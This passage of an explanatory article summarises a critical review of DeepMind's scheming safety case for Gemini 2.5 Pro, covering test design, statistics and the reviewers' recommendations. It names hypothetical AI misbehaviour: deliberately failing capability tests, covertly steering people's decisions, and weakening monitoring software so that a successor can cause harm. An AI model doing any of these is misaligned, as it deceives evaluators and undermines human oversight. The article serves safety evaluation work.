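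The evidence that DeepMind cited for this assumption is also weak. One of its two main sources on situational awareness also discusses AI failures that don't require it. The reviewers found only an intuitive comparison, and no threat modelling, behind the claim that oversight stops all but the most skilled employees. DeepMind itself had noted that a model can work faster than people and may receive weaker oversight because close checking is expensive. The argument also doesn't cover a model that weakens monitoring software while helping to write it, so that a more capable successor can cause the harm.

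At the proof stage, the reviewers examined the inference from failed tests to missing abilities. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If a model with situational awareness failed each distinct test half the time, the probability of failing all of them would be 1 in 2,048 for eleven independent tests but 1 in 8 for three. Such a model could also fail because it is poor at using tools.

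The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave real support. In the test of steering people towards bad decisions, models influenced 35–56% of decisions without detection, which is weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

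They also criticised DeepMind for claiming only that one of the two abilities is missing. If harm requires both, the absence of either is enough to prevent it, and claiming only this can make us more confident in the conclusion. Suppose we were 80% confident that the model lacked stealth and 80% confident that it lacked situational awareness. If our doubts were independent, we could be 96% confident that it lacked at least one. But a model that recognised the tests might fail both sets on purpose. If the two judgements can only be wrong together, our confidence stays at 80%. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might fail on purpose but gave no argument to rule it out.

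The reviewers' remaining complaints concern interpretation. The headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" covers more than an argument about scheming does. The paper's abstract more carefully says "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or meant it as research. They applied the standard for a release decision, so some of their criticism would be too harsh if it was only research. DeepMind listed several doubts of its own, but didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

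### What the reviewers recommended

The reviewers want a developer to publish a structured argument with a precise claim, the decision it supports, and the conditions that would invalidate it. For each proxy test, the developer should explain why the result is evidence about real use, how it chose the pass mark, and how it tried to detect deliberate failure. If details must stay confidential, it should say that they exist and show them to trusted outsiders. Ideally, those outsiders would also run the tests themselves and vary the prompts.

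Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, because that account could limit what they think of. They should also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer's conclusion doesn't follow. One counter-case against DeepMind's argument is that behavioural tests alone are not enough when the stakes are so high. Safety engineers often want the probability of the worst failures to be around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent runs without a failure.

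The reviewers therefore ask for other evidence, such as controls on how a model changes after testing, independent checks of the test software, and staff with the authority to stop a release. These measures would help with faults that a better proxy can't fix, such as an update that gives the model a new ability after the tests, but they would not make weak proxies strong.

Timing is a greater problem for reviewers of AI models than for cryptographers. The error in OCB2 was still worth finding after 14 years because OCB2 was an international standard. DeepMind's argument covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months, but the review appeared eleven months after the argument. The reviewers had noticed many of the problems when they first read the argument. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected it early and asked DeepMind for the missing description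 of the system before doing the rest of the work.
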